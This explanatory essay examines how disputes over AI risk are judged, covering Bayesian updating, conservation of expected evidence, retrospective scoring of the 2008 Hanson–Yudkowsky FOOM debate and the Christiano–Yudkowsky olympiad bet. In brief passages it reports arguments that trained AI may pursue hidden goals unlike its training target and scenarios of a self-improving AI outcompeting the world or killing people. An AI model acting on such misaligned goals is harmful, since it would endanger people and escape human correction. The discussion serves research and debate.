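# Settling who ignored the evidence in disputes over AI risk

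## What it means to accuse someone of failing to update

Researchers, forecasters and commentators disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI will be. Some think a machine far more capable than people would very probably kill everyone. Others put the chance at one in several million, or decline to give a number. The argument has gone on for well over a decade, and AI has changed a great deal in that time, so each side has had many chances to ask why the other has not changed its mind. To *update*, a term these debates borrow from probability theory, is to change how probable you think a claim is in response to evidence. To accuse someone of failing to update is to say that the evidence should have changed their mind but did not.

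The most worried camp centres on MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI holds that superintelligence built with present methods would very probably kill everyone. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (2023) gave the core of MIRI's reasoning. He argued that training a mind toward a goal does not make it care about that goal, and that it will probably end up caring about odd correlates of the training signal that contain nothing people would call good. Researchers such as Paul Christiano take the danger seriously but think it much less likely. Optimists point to how well present systems behave. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) said "Alignment is doing pretty well", citing how training on human feedback had turned unruly language models into helpful assistants. Sceptics doubt the argument for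 catastrophe, or doubt that AI will soon be powerful enough for it to matter.

A fairly typical accusation came from an internet forum commenter, who wrote that Yudkowsky "can't update well on evidence at all, especially if it contradicts doom". Yudkowsky had been saying publicly that nobody has any idea what goes on inside modern AI models, because they are inscrutable piles of numbers. By then researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, had published partial analyses of several such models. The commenter granted that this work was not much evidence against doom, but thought it was plainly wrong to say it was no evidence at all.

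Another participant replied that the charge rested on the assumption that findings from today's weak systems will carry over to much stronger ones. Someone who denies this can assign different probabilities to the same observations, and will then update by a different amount without making any mistake. The participant also objected to treating disagreement as a symptom of bad reasoning. Accusers who infer a faulty updating procedure before they know why the other person disagrees are assuming what they are trying to prove.

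The commenter also had a second complaint, which the reply about weak and strong systems did not address. "We know nothing about what goes on inside" is a factual statement, and it is false if anyone knows anything. The commenter and Yudkowsky's defender disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant by it. The defender took him to mean that no one could write by hand the algorithms that the models have learned. The commenter answered that people know plenty about things they could never build, such as a video game. A similar question came up under Soares's post, where someone who had spoken with him reported that Soares does not claim "literally zero understanding" of neural networks and sees real progress in interpretability. A charge of ignoring evidence can thus turn out to be partly a dispute about wording, and probability theory cannot settle that part.

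### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

For the rest, there is a standard account of how far evidence should move a person. Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. There is 1 sick patient for every 4 healthy ones, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result is three times as likely in a sick patient, so it multiplies the odds of sickness by three, from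 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%.

A negative test result has its own likelihood ratio. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of the sick and 70% of the healthy test negative, a ratio of 1 to 7, so a negative result lowers the odds of sickness to 1:28, a probability of about 3.4%. Harvard's *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's*, a teaching video about Lyme disease, also uses a separate ratio for each result of a yes-or-no test.

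Suppose A thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and B thinks it is 10% likely. Both see a piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, and they agree on that ratio. A's odds go from 9:1 to 3:1, so A falls to 75%. B's odds go from 1:9 to 1:27, so B falls to 3.6%. Both have updated correctly, yet they still disagree sharply, and A's odds are still 81 times B's, as they were before the evidence. Evidence whose strength they agree on moves both in the same direction, and it takes a good deal of it to change the mind of the one who was more confident in the claim. A second, independent piece of the same strength would bring A to 50% and B to about 1.2%.

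One might object that each of them also has the other's opinion as evidence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a person should give the conclusions of an epistemic peer the same weight as their own. (A peer is, roughly, someone equally likely to judge the matter correctly.) On that view, A and B ought to move toward each other just from learning that they disagree. But this only helps if each counts the other as a peer. In the dispute over AI risk, people who say "You can't update on evidence" are often also denying that the other person is a peer, and so giving a reason not to weigh that person's opinion equally.

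Suppose next that A rejects the ratio of 3 and thinks the evidence is only 1.2 times likelier if the claim is false. A's odds then fall from 9:1 to 7.5:1, or from 90% to about 88%. An onlooker who thinks the ratio is 3 expects A to drop fifteen points and sees a drop of two. The onlooker cannot tell whether A is being stubborn, because a stubborn person who privately accepted the ratio of 3 but understated their change of mind could report the same 88%. If each observation had a ratio of 1.2, it would take about twelve independent observations to bring A down to even odds.

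The forum exchange shows where a ratio of 1.2 might come from. Suppose the claim is that superintelligence built with present methods would be catastrophic, and the evidence is that present systems behave well. Using invented figures, someone who is sure that weak systems resemble strong ones in the relevant way might put the probability of good behaviour now at 90% if the claim is false and 30% if it is true, which gives the ratio of 3. A thinks there is only a 25% chance that the resemblance holds, and that without it, present systems would behave well 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true. For A, the probability of good behaviour if the claim is true is therefore 75% (a quarter of 30% plus three quarters of 90%), and the ratio is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2.

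So A and the onlooker can agree on every conditional figure and differ only on the one-in-four estimate of whether weak systems resemble strong ones. That resemblance is what philosophers of science call an auxiliary hypothesis, a further assumption needed to get a testable prediction out of a central claim. It is also what the two should be arguing about. If A has no good reason for the one-in-four, A is wrong, perhaps badly, but the mistake is in that estimate and not in how A responded to the evidence.

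### What an accuser has to establish

An accusation of failing to update needs to state what the person believed before, how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis, and what the person believes now. Most accusations in the AI debate include at most one of these.

The earlier belief is often hard to pin down, partly because people are vague and partly because one side is more used to thinking in explicit probabilities than the other. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* observes that many doubters judge evidence conservatively, in a way that does not translate neatly into probabilities over outcomes. They may set aside a hypothesis for lack of support without ever giving it a number that could later look too low. Even a sceptic who has given a number may doubt that such estimates are sound. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, as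 Joe Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, but Thorstad later called that too generous and doubted that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense.

Accusers most often skip the likelihoods. In the discussion under Soares's post, one commenter argued that anyone who began to worry because of confident predictions about hidden goals inside AI systems should worry less on finding those predictions unsubstantiated. That may well be right, but it depends on whether the predictions, if true, would have left visible traces in the systems of 2023. The lack of traces counts against the predictions if so, but means little if nobody should have expected traces that early, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1. Another critic in the same discussion had a good question for people who say that today's models merely predict human values and do not hold them: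 what do you know that makes you likelier to say this in worlds where it is true? Answering either question requires a likelihood ratio, and a person on either side who can't give one shouldn't be confident about the direction of the update. The best remedy is for both parties to state their probabilities before the event, which also makes it possible to score, in bits, who did better.

One can ask people what they believe now, but observers tend to infer it from visible movement, and how much movement to expect depends on the person's model of how the truth will come out. If someone at 50% on doom moves one percentage point at a time, up or down with equal chance, they will take 2,500 moves on average to reach certainty either way; with ten-point moves, they will take 25. So one would expect small, frequent changes from a person who learns gradually. A comment under *You should update by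 +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes another person at 50%, who thinks that doom, if it comes, is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years and will give no warning. That person's typical weekly change is about a tenth of a point. They should expect a weekly change larger than a point only if doom arrives, which works out to half of one such change on average. An outsider who watched both people for a year would call the second one closed-minded, but barely moving is the correct response given that person's model, though the model itself may be a bad one.

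### Conservation of expected evidence

There is one kind of failure that no choice of likelihoods can excuse. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) is the source that people in these debates usually cite for it, although the rule is an ordinary theorem of probability. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry under the same title, gives its other names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

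P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A person's credence before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the credences they could hold afterward, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In the medical test example, 42% of patients test positive, which raises the doctor's credence to about 43%, and 58% test negative, which lowers it to about 3.4%. The weighted average is 20%, the doctor's credence before the test.

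If E would raise the probability of H, then the absence of E must lower it, so an outcome and its absence can't both count as support. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated both an improper life and a proper one as proof of guilt, the latter on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. They also took either fear or calm in prison as proof. Anyone who followed a single trial heard the argument for only one of the two outcomes and might have found it reasonable. They could see the fault only if they knew what the accuser would have said about the opposite outcome, which is Yudkowsky's explanation of why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

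Carlsmith recalls overhearing, in 2018, someone worried about AI risk who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". A person who follows that policy can expect observation to make them more worried and never less, which the rule excludes. Carlsmith also imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of doom below one in a thousand until the argument for it appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If that person thinks such a paper is 10% likely, and would go above 1% on reading it, then their credence today should already be above one in a thousand to account for the chance that the paper appears.

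Because the rule is so well known in these circles, people also use it as a debating move. *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a fictional dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir demands an example of real scientific understanding of neural networks, and Simplicia offers one. He dismisses it, then cites conservation of expected evidence and counts her failure to give a good example as further confirmation of his views. That inference would be legitimate if a good example would have lowered his confidence, but the dialogue leaves the reader wondering whether any example would have.

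The rule is also easily misapplied against people who have done nothing wrong, because it allows people to predict which way their beliefs will move. Carlsmith's example is a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They can be 99% sure that their confidence will rise by one point, because there is a 1% chance that it will collapse. Carlsmith credits a further case to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that, if there is one, it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile down the river there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You therefore think it 80% likely that you will see no sign and your risk will rise to 10%. A sceptic who thinks that powerful AI is likely and probably safe is in about this position, and can expect to grow more worried for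 years without being inconsistent.

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a complaint about people whose credence in AI risk creeps upward over a long period. Onlookers say that these people should notice the trend and jump to the end of it. Sometimes they should, but credence can also creep upward because a reassuring sign keeps failing to appear. Yudkowsky once drew suspicion by remarking that learning almost any specific fact about a subject would have moved his opinion in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) defends the remark as an application of his own rule that if nearly everything you could learn would push you one way, your present credence is too low and you should raise it now. A commenter there offers the planning fallacy as an example. Hardly anyone knows which setback will delay a project, but nearly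 any setback would, so the estimate should be longer before the first one happens.

The rule does limit the chance people can give to a large change in their credence. If a credence has more than a 1/x chance of rising x-fold, its expected future value is higher than its present one. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith calculates that, starting from Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, the chance of ever seeing evidence that puts the risk above 0.2% can be at most one in ten thousand. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% confident of doom can allow at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

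An accuser can use this even when the two sides cannot agree on likelihoods, because it compares a person only with their own expectations. Carlsmith applied it to himself. In an earlier report he had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, so he was committed to being, on average, 92% confident of survival once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than those numbers implied, and he concluded that the 5% had been too low.

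## Who came off better in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spent several weeks arguing on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, about what would happen once someone built a self-improving AI. MIRI later published the exchange as a book. People call it the FOOM debate, after the sound an intelligence explosion might make. Both took advanced AI seriously when few others did, but they disagreed about how it would arrive. Several people have tried to judge from later events who was right, and so whose later opinions deserve more weight. Their attempts are a good test of how much anyone can learn by looking back.

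### What the two men expected

Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, a very fast and abrupt rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human control. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes Yudkowsky's description of this scenario, which Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. A programming team much like those of the time would combine some deep insights of its own with published research, work in its basement for a while, and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI would then improve itself until nobody could compete with it. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had developed nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

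Garfinkel picks out the main reasons Yudkowsky gave. A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte. The brain does not look very complicated next to a computer operating system. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's architecture but do no science, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference. Natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. If these points are right, intelligence depends more on a few insights about design than on a mass of detail, and a small group might find them first.

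Hanson thought the mass of detail was most of what mattered. He stressed computing power and "content", meaning accumulated knowledge and data. He expected progress to come in many modest pieces from many organisations that would trade with and copy one another, so no single project would get far ahead. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help it build better tools, and asked why anyone should expect it to outgrow the rest of the economy. He also expected the first human-level machines to be "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, rather than AI designed from scratch.

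Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how a machine would acquire knowledge. Cyc is a database of common-sense facts that people have entered by hand in a formal language since the 1980s. Hanson predicted that AIs able to use it would be feasible "well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings". Yudkowsky's hopes and fears both centered on general methods that could learn almost anything.

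### The claim and the four conditions

In 2021 Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky about AI progress over the next few years. In his reply, Yudkowsky said that he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate" when compared with what happened. He said his early judgement of how important artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be had also held up better than that of most early effective altruists. He suggested that Christiano could start to build a similar reputation by saying what he found bold and predictable about the next five years.

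Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, denied that this was a track record. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes the credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that a person who wants a forecaster's prestige must register forecasts beforehand, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. The FOOM debate arguably meets the first condition, since both men published dated statements. It does badly on the others, because neither man gave a rule for deciding who had won and their most quotable claims included no numbers.

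Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress himself, thought the charge was unfair as first worded. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also said he thought his own forecasts about AGI were better than the typical ones on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, but admitted that he had little record to prove it. His position is consistent, because he can believe his forecasts are better and still accept that strangers have no reason to take his word for it.

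An episode from the same spring shows why the conditions matter. In April 2022, the Metaculus community's median date for a weak form of general AI moved about five years earlier. Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for updating so late and wondered whether they could predict what their own forecast would be in three years. In May, the median moved earlier again by a similar amount. In a comment on Jotto999's post, he claimed the second move as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

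Eli Tyre, a fellow commenter, replied that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he had only asked a question. Another commenter, artifex, responded with forecasts for a separate Metaculus question, about general AI rather than the weak form. They gave an 80% chance that at some point in the next three years its median date would move at least five years earlier, and an 85% chance that at some point in that period it would move at least five years later. Both happened. The date was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and later March 2038. But artifex claimed hardly any credit, because getting both right only required noticing that the date fluctuates a lot.

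The forecasters whom Yudkowsky mocked were not obviously foolish to change their forecasts either. One of them, David Johnston, explained that he had forecast 2034 when the community forecast was 2042, and that he moved to 2026 after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both handle text and play games. The question required one system to do such varied things, and his main doubt, which Gato removed, had been whether anyone would bother to combine them. Gato was little news to someone who had only been wondering whether AI was capable of the tasks, since it put together components that researchers had already published. As in the previous section, the likelihood ratio depends on what a person was uncertain about, which an onlooker usually can't see.

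Yudkowsky had said he kept his own numbers back because he feared that probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions". Jotto999 answered that people get better at this with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his research on forecasters, and asked how Yudkowsky could know that his intuitions were any good without testing them. Readers found a few pieces of a more conventional record, but too few to say much about his judgement. A public registry showed two bets that he had lost and none that he had won, and he had bought stocks on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year.

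### Scoring the debate item by item

The commenters judged the debate anyway, and some of their conclusions are fairly solid. Zack Davis called Hanson's prediction about Cyc "pretty clearly falsified" by large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of ordinary writing. Nobody first had to build a machine that reasoned its way through Cyc. Davis thought the models probably also counted against Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. The case on Cyc has since become stronger, because language models in 2026 read, summarise and write about nearly anything, and no system built on hand-entered facts comes close.

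But Garfinkel counted the same models as evidence for Hanson. In his reading, a large part of the debate was Hanson insisting that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and content, and recent progress has needed huge amounts of both. Garfinkel grants that Hanson was not imagining anything like deep learning either. Davis and Garfinkel can both be right, because Hanson was right that a capable AI would need an enormous amount of content but wrong about the form in which a machine would first be able to use it. Whether large language models favor Hanson or Yudkowsky therefore depends on which statement from 2008 is being tested.

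Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, but he thought Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on two large questions. On general optimism about how far AI would get, he wrote that "it seems clear that Eliezer won" and that Hanson looked unusually bad. On whether progress would come from general methods or from engineering for each domain, he thought Yudkowsky again looked unusually good and Hanson looked typical.

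Christiano especially criticized how Hanson had arrived at a timeline of about 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their own specialty had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. At a constant pace, an answer of 5% implies 400 years for the whole distance, and 10% implies 200. Christiano went back to the oldest answers, including that of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had said 5% for analogical reasoning, a subject she had studied through puzzles about strings of letters. He tried ten such puzzles on a 2022 OpenAI model, and it got nine right. By then, many of the tasks on which the experts had reported slow progress were more or less solved, and he thought a repeat of the survey would produce much higher percentages.

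That judgement has also held up. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while general-purpose AI now does a wide range of skilled work. Which will reach human level first is still an open question, but Hanson is now very unlikely to be right about it.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was doing badly on the size of the project, which he called one of the foundational claims of the debate. He noted that AI development had become a billion-dollar business, that important results came increasingly from giant projects, and that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy than it did then". People were now arguing about whether a company already worth trillions could grow explosively to the size of the world economy, which he considered a different question.

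Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He recalled that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, which is not so far from nine. He guessed that the best nine of the 30 could have worked about 80% as fast as the whole group, because a few people contribute most of the value. Small software teams have often beaten organisations a hundred times their size. He argued that in 2016 someone could have pointed to AI projects with 500 employees and said no small team could catch up, but a small team later did.

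Christiano answered that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not come anywhere near taking over the world. He put the number of people who built each one lower than Habryka did, at fewer than ten, depending on how one counts those who worked on shared infrastructure. In Yudkowsky's scenario, ten people with a better idea build something that outperforms everyone else's AI combined, but by 2022 performance depended mostly on scale and engineering. Habryka suggested that a small team might use AI coding tools to race ahead. Christiano replied that a team tripling its output with a tool that is also sold to everybody else sounds much more like the economy Hanson described than like Yudkowsky's small team in a basement.

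Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted. Habryka was picturing an AI that spends a few thousand dollars on a biological weapon and kills nearly everyone, which would not look like a company growing to any size. Christiano said that Yudkowsky had been quite specific in 2008 about an AI so good at research that it soon builds more than the rest of the world combined. The figure of twenty orders of magnitude supports Christiano's account of what Yudkowsky wrote. Habryka's version may be a better theory, but it is a later one, and its success would not show that the 2008 version was right.

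In 2023, ten months after the first exchange, Davis returned with the list of contributors to GPT-4, which had 290 names after he removed duplicates. Habryka agreed that this was "definitely counterevidence" and said he had moved away from his hypothesis more broadly over the past year, though he still expected many small groups to stay within about twelve months of the front. People in this literature rarely acknowledge changing their minds in response to contrary evidence, as Habryka did here. The comparison is a little rough, since the 290 include lawyers and product managers, while Christiano's "fewer than ten" for GPT-3 left out much of the supporting staff. A count that treated both models alike would probably still show a large increase.

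By 2026 the leading AI companies employ thousands of people and spend far more on computing than anyone did in 2022, and no team of ten has built a leading model. AI does a good deal of the programming at those companies, so the feedback that Yudkowsky described, in which AI speeds up work on AI, has begun in some form. But it is happening inside large firms that sell the same tools to their customers, as several of their rivals do. Yudkowsky can still say that the abrupt part comes later, and nothing so far rules that out. But he was wrong about the period before it, when he expected AI to have little effect on anything until a small group surprised everybody.

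The commenters also discussed Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the distance between either of them and a chimpanzee. Christiano took this to imply that AI would pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance, and he thought this prediction was "faring poorly across domains". He said game-playing programs and language models had both spent a long time being mediocre. Others read the argument as a claim about brain design that implied nothing about speed. Yudkowsky has since said he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent idiot to apparent Einstein. Language models took several years to go from botching school arithmetic to helping with research mathematics, which is slower than someone expecting a hard takeoff would have predicted, but much faster than someone expecting 300 years would have.

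Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's view had held up better than Hanson's across their 2008 disagreements as a whole. That seems fair, with the large exception of who would build advanced AI and how suddenly, the issue the debate was named after.

### Garfinkel's list and the double standard

A month after Jotto999's post, Garfinkel widened the question from one debate to Yudkowsky's whole career. Yudkowsky had just written that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI, and Garfinkel argued that people should not give his estimate more weight than the estimates of others who had thought hard about the subject. Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

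He called two of them fairly clear-cut. Around 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and extinction by default if it came before superintelligence. In 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It had also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, with promises in the documentation to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. The next three examples are more open to dispute: the FOOM scenario, the confidence with which Yudkowsky presented the early arguments for AI risk, and his use of theorems about rational choice to draw conclusions about how an advanced AI will behave ("coherence arguments"). The last example was that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with the other five.

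Garfinkel was open about having chosen cases that reflect badly on Yudkowsky. His heading for them includes the word "cherry-picked", and he wrote that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. A reader of his link-post on LessWrong asked why, if he knew the examples were cherry-picked, he had not picked them some other way. Garfinkel later explained how he had chosen them, and said that not explaining this at the start was a significant oversight. Some years earlier he had read old white papers and mailing lists, and had come away thinking that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind. He then realised that he could not defend them as a representative sample, and he did not want to spend the time on a full accounting, so he labelled them as cherry-picked.

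The label is honest, but a list of failures still can't show that they are typical, so it doesn't establish Garfinkel's further claim that Yudkowsky has a tendency toward dramatic overconfidence. Habryka objected that the two clearest examples date from when Yudkowsky was about twenty, that he has long disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and that he described his forecast of 2008 or 2010 as "only a guess". Garfinkel replied that few people of that age found an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within about a decade, and that the case, though only one data point, is relevant because it resembles Yudkowsky's present view. Garfinkel's sixth example was weaker, because Yudkowsky had in fact written a mock dialogue with himself about a teenage futurist who in 1999 expected superhuman AI by 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015, and had called that futurist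 "plainly and simply wrong".

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought that the critics were switching standards to suit themselves. When Yudkowsky pointed to qualitative successes, Jotto999 answered that only scored forecasts make a track record, but he promoted on Twitter Garfinkel's post about qualitative failures. Bensinger was willing to count only scored forecasts or to include qualitative predictions, as long as the same standard applied to successes and failures. He added that track records would matter much less if only scored forecasts counted. He guessed that a hundred past forecasts about AI benchmarks would supply somewhere between 1% and 10% of the evidence about how well a person reasons about AGI.

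Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's list was not a track record either, but argued that if someone without a scored record says he has been anticipating events well, others may point to things he said that look wrong. This works as a reply to a boast, because a single counterexample, representative or not, is enough to refute "I keep getting this right". Bensinger's complaint does hold against anyone who treats the list as proof that Yudkowsky's judgement is poor. That is a claim about his average, and it requires the systematic accounting that Garfinkel decided not to do.

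### Why looking back misleads

All of these people were retrodicting, which means judging, after an event, how well a theory would have predicted it. The best-known reason to distrust retrodiction comes from an experiment in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short account of an obscure historical episode, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. One group did not learn the ending. Four other groups each read that a different ending had occurred, so most of these students received false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

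| Ending of the war | Average estimate, ending not given | Average estimate by those told that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students rated the ending they believed had happened as a good deal more likely than the uninformed group did. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew an ending to answer as if they did not, and they still gave that ending too high a probability. So telling people to ignore the outcome does not get rid of the bias, and people are mostly unaware that they have it.

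Anyone who asks in 2026 how likely chatbots looked from 2008 is in the same position as those students. The effect of hindsight bias on the score depends on whether it applies to both theories or only one. Suppose that two theories, judged honestly in advance, would have given some event probabilities of 10% and 30%. The likelihood ratio is then 3 in favor of the second. If hindsight adds twenty points to both, they become 30% and 50%, and the ratio shrinks to about 1.7. But a partisan may apply hindsight to only one theory. If both should have 30% and he remembers his own as having given 50%, he credits it with a ratio of about 1.7 when the correct ratio is 1.

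AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, is a real example of this difficulty. Yudkowsky has said that AlphaGo was surprising on Hanson's gradualist view, and that one can always find some abstract measure afterwards on which progress was smooth. The second point is right, but when a critic challenged Bensinger to name a failed prediction that Yudkowsky had admitted, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he "wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo" and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. If the event surprised both men, it favours whichever of them was less surprised, and to find that out we would need the probabilities they held in 2015, which neither wrote down. Davis, who had found the clearest item against Hanson, warned in the same comment that explaining why your view was "less surprised" by events is not much harder than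 rationalising the view in the first place.

Choosing which disagreements to count distorts the verdict as much as misremembering the odds does. Suppose a debate contained twenty points of disagreement, and events were equally likely to favour either side on each. A debater who drew five points at random would find all five in his favour about 3% of the time, but if he could choose the five, he would succeed more than 99% of the time, since he would need only five wins among the twenty. Those wins may all be genuine, but they tell a listener almost nothing, because he could have produced them whether or not he was the better forecaster.

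### What looking back can still establish

Most of these objections don't apply to Hanson's sentence about Cyc. He published it at the time and said which of two things would come well before the other, so nobody has to reconstruct what he meant or how he felt. Hindsight can show that such a claim failed, but not how much credit he should lose, because he gave no probability. Suppose a rival gave a 60% chance that Hanson was wrong on this point. If Hanson was only 60% sure of himself, he gave a 40% chance that he was wrong, and the rival beats him by a ratio of 1.5 in the probability given to that outcome. If he was 99% sure, the ratio is 60.

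Testimony that goes against the speaker's own side also deserves more weight. Christiano had good reason to mark Yudkowsky down but still rated him above Hanson overall. Habryka made concessions about small teams after defending them at length, and Yudkowsky made concessions about the village idiot and Einstein. None of them was picking examples to flatter himself, so their testimony doesn't need the usual discount for selection. It is still better to read such verdicts in the original. In his reply to Garfinkel, Habryka at first cited Christiano as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. He then added a correction, saying Christiano thought Hanson had come away looking better than Yudkowsky on how discontinuous and how competitive AI progress would be.

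Christiano found the argument about small teams rather unproductive. He told Habryka that it mostly reinforced Jotto999's point, because people who want new evidence to change anyone's mind have to predict something about the world first. Habryka said he would try to come up with concrete questions. Christiano and Yudkowsky had by then agreed on one, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

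## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on mathematical olympiad gold

The bet grew out of an argument about how abrupt AI takeoff would be. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that somewhat weaker AI would change the economy a great deal before superintelligence arrived. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky typed out his objections to the essay as he read it, then debated them directly with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November, and the argument continued in other conversations and comment threads.

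Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what AI would do before it became superintelligent, so they should have disagreed about something that would happen soon. Christiano said he was willing to bet about "whatever you want", but they agreed on only one question to bet on, and it had little to do with takeoff.

### Why a bet was hard to find

Yudkowsky explained that he seldom has confident views about particular events in the next few years. He thought it would be very hard to find anything that he considered 75% likely within five years and Christiano 25% likely, because "the Future isn't that easy to predict". Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky spreads his probability over many possible futures, so he could give a 16% chance to sudden, enormous progress in some field without thinking that moderate progress there was more likely than not.

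*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in February 2022, set out the final terms. In a comment, Yudkowsky listed three events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends, and somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until humanity had already faced the danger from misaligned AI.

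Christiano was happy to bet on growth. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045, and proposed that Yudkowsky should win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first. That might be the case if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Anyone who expects fairly normal life followed by a sudden catastrophe has this problem, because the event that would prove them right comes too late for the credit to be useful. Yudkowsky could therefore hold his view for decades without much of it being tested, though this doesn't show that he was avoiding a test.

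The two also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make really surprising predictions, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Christiano thought milder versions of the items on Yudkowsky's list might have worked, such as a bet on whether anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run. He said worldviews are not usually "falsified so much as modestly undermined".

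Without a bet, they went back to arguing about past events. Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He said that, if true, this struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI, but he was having trouble finding how many frames MuZero, an earlier program, would have needed. Without that figure, nobody could say how big the jump was, let alone how likely Christiano should have thought it beforehand.

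Onlookers argued about which of the two had been reluctant to bet. One asked for a single example of a concrete bet that Yudkowsky had offered and Christiano had refused. Yudkowsky's list comes close to providing one, but he gave no probabilities for its items.

### The question they settled on

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best pre-university mathematicians. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Some researchers had set an "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that could win gold.

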